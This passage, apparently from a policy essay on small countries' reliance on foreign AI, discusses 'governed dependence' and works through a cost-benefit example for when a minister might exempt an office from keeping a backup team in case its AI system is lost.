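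Small countries may have no realistic alternative to relying on foreign AI. Ibrahimov argues that they should aim for "governed dependence", in which a government deliberately fits imported systems to its own priorities and makes sure it can check them. A fixed limit on the indicator, with no exemptions, would forbid such dependence even where the benefits were large.

The minister's exemption exists for such cases. Suppose a backup team costs $1 million a year and would prevent $20 million of losses if the office lost its AI system. The team is worth its cost if the chance of losing the system in a given year is above 5 percent. If the chance is only 1 percent, the team prevents an average of $200,000 of losses a year, and the minister should sign the exemption and publish the calculation. The drills should continue, because the $20 million will go up if the office gives the AI system more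 work, and an exemption that made sense in year 4 may no longer do so in year 6.
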